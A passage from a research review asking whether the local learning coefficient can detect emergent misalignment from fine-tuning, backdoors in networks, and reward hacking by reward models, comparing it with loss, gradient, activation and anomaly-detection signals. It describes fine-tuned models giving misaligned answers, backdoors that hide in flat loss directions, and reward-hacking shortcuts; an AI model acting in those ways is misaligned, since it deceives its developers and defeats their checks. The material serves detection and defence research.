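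To find sharp turns in training, they compared each vector's position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later. They drew an arrow from the current position to each of the other two and calculated the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, because the arrows then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the vector has reversed direction.

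In the first round of risky advice, the cosine spiked at about step 200, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds the spike disappeared, and the cosine went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient showed no clear peak, apart from one around step 200 that Rao and colleagues consider spurious.

This casts doubt on both signals as general detectors, but it doesn't refute the earlier results. Rao and colleagues studied a single model. In their text, they also compare the spike from the smallest LoRA version with misalignment scores from a larger one, and the two versions may not change at the same time.

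Rao and colleagues also found that the behaviour is fragile. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But this depended largely on the safe answers being longer. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign the model again.

Errors can also come from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models across 13 fine-tuning datasets. Ministral-3-14B had the largest measured shift towards misalignment, but it had also lost much of its general capability, and that loss can lower a model's scores even if its dispositions haven't changed. If an LLC curve jumped at the same time, the jump might reflect the lost capability more than misalignment.

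The fine-tuning loss, a simpler signal than the LLC, may already track misalignment well enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as the fine-tuning loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, but none led to a solution with a similar or lower loss and much better alignment. An LLC estimate would be useful here only if it provided information that the loss curve doesn't.

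Researchers can also partly predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity on test prompts with its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts, before any fine-tuning. The further a test prompt's activity was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

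These emergent-misalignment studies used the direction of the LoRA vectors, the size of the gradient, the training loss, internal activity and the models' answers. None tracked an LLC, so their results don't show whether it would work better or worse than these measures. But Li and colleagues' method could help choose the prompts for a data-refined LLC before fine-tuning begins.

### Backdoors and reward models

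There appears to be no published LLC curve for a network that is acquiring a backdoor. The closest work is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which uses SGLD, a sampler also used to estimate the LLC, for a different measurement. It generates many slightly altered copies of a trained network and records how the loss on each input varies across them.

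If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, damaging it should raise the loss on both. Suppose normal images depend mainly on parameter a and triggered images mainly on parameter b. Altering a changes the loss on all the normal images together, while altering b changes the loss on the triggered ones. The loss on a triggered image will therefore have little correlation with the losses on a trusted set of normal images, which is the warning sign.

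On a standard benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, this method averaged 0.93 for defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked well on several backdoors in language models, including some disguised to fool methods based on internal activity.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in directions where the loss on normal data is nearly flat, because it has to leave normal behaviour intact. These directions contribute least to an LLC estimate on normal data, as in the first row of the table on rare triggers, which suggests why an ordinary LLC would do worse. Measuring each input separately avoids averaging out the backdoor's effect.

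The developer doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but the method can only raise a warning once a triggered input arrives. It also doesn't show when the network learned the backdoor. Researchers could apply the method to successive checkpoints of a deliberately backdoored network and compare the results with the LLC at the same checkpoints.

Reward models have been studied even less. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of human raters, and developers train the language model to get high scores. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* argues that a reward model might learn a simple shortcut, such as preferring longer answers, if this fits the human ratings almost as well as judging quality does. The free-energy formula would then favour the shortcut on a small enough dataset. The argument is theoretical, and the study didn't measure the LLC of a reward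 model.

Other signals have already had some success in predicting the resulting reward hacking, in which a model's reward goes up while the quality of its answers goes down. Barez and colleagues combine the reward model's uncertainty, the drift in the trained model's policy and the diversity of its outputs into one predictor. They report that it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't about 82% of the time. An LLC-based warning should at least match this before anyone relies on it.

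### Predicting a transition in advance

To use any measure as a safeguard, developers would have to decide before training what range of values is acceptable and what they will do if a value falls outside it. Barez and colleagues describe such a procedure, which ends with retesting the model after the intervention. They found no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.

Setting such a range for the LLC would be difficult even in the grid experiment. Estimates for networks with the same corner policy had a standard deviation of 47, so a value that is unusual in one run might be normal in another.

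Other methods do seem able to forecast some abilities. Barez and colleagues cite research that fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models, trained with up to four times as much computation, would have the ability. But the evidence for the LLC is still largely retrospective, and their November 2026 review found no case in which the LLC had predicted a transition in advance.
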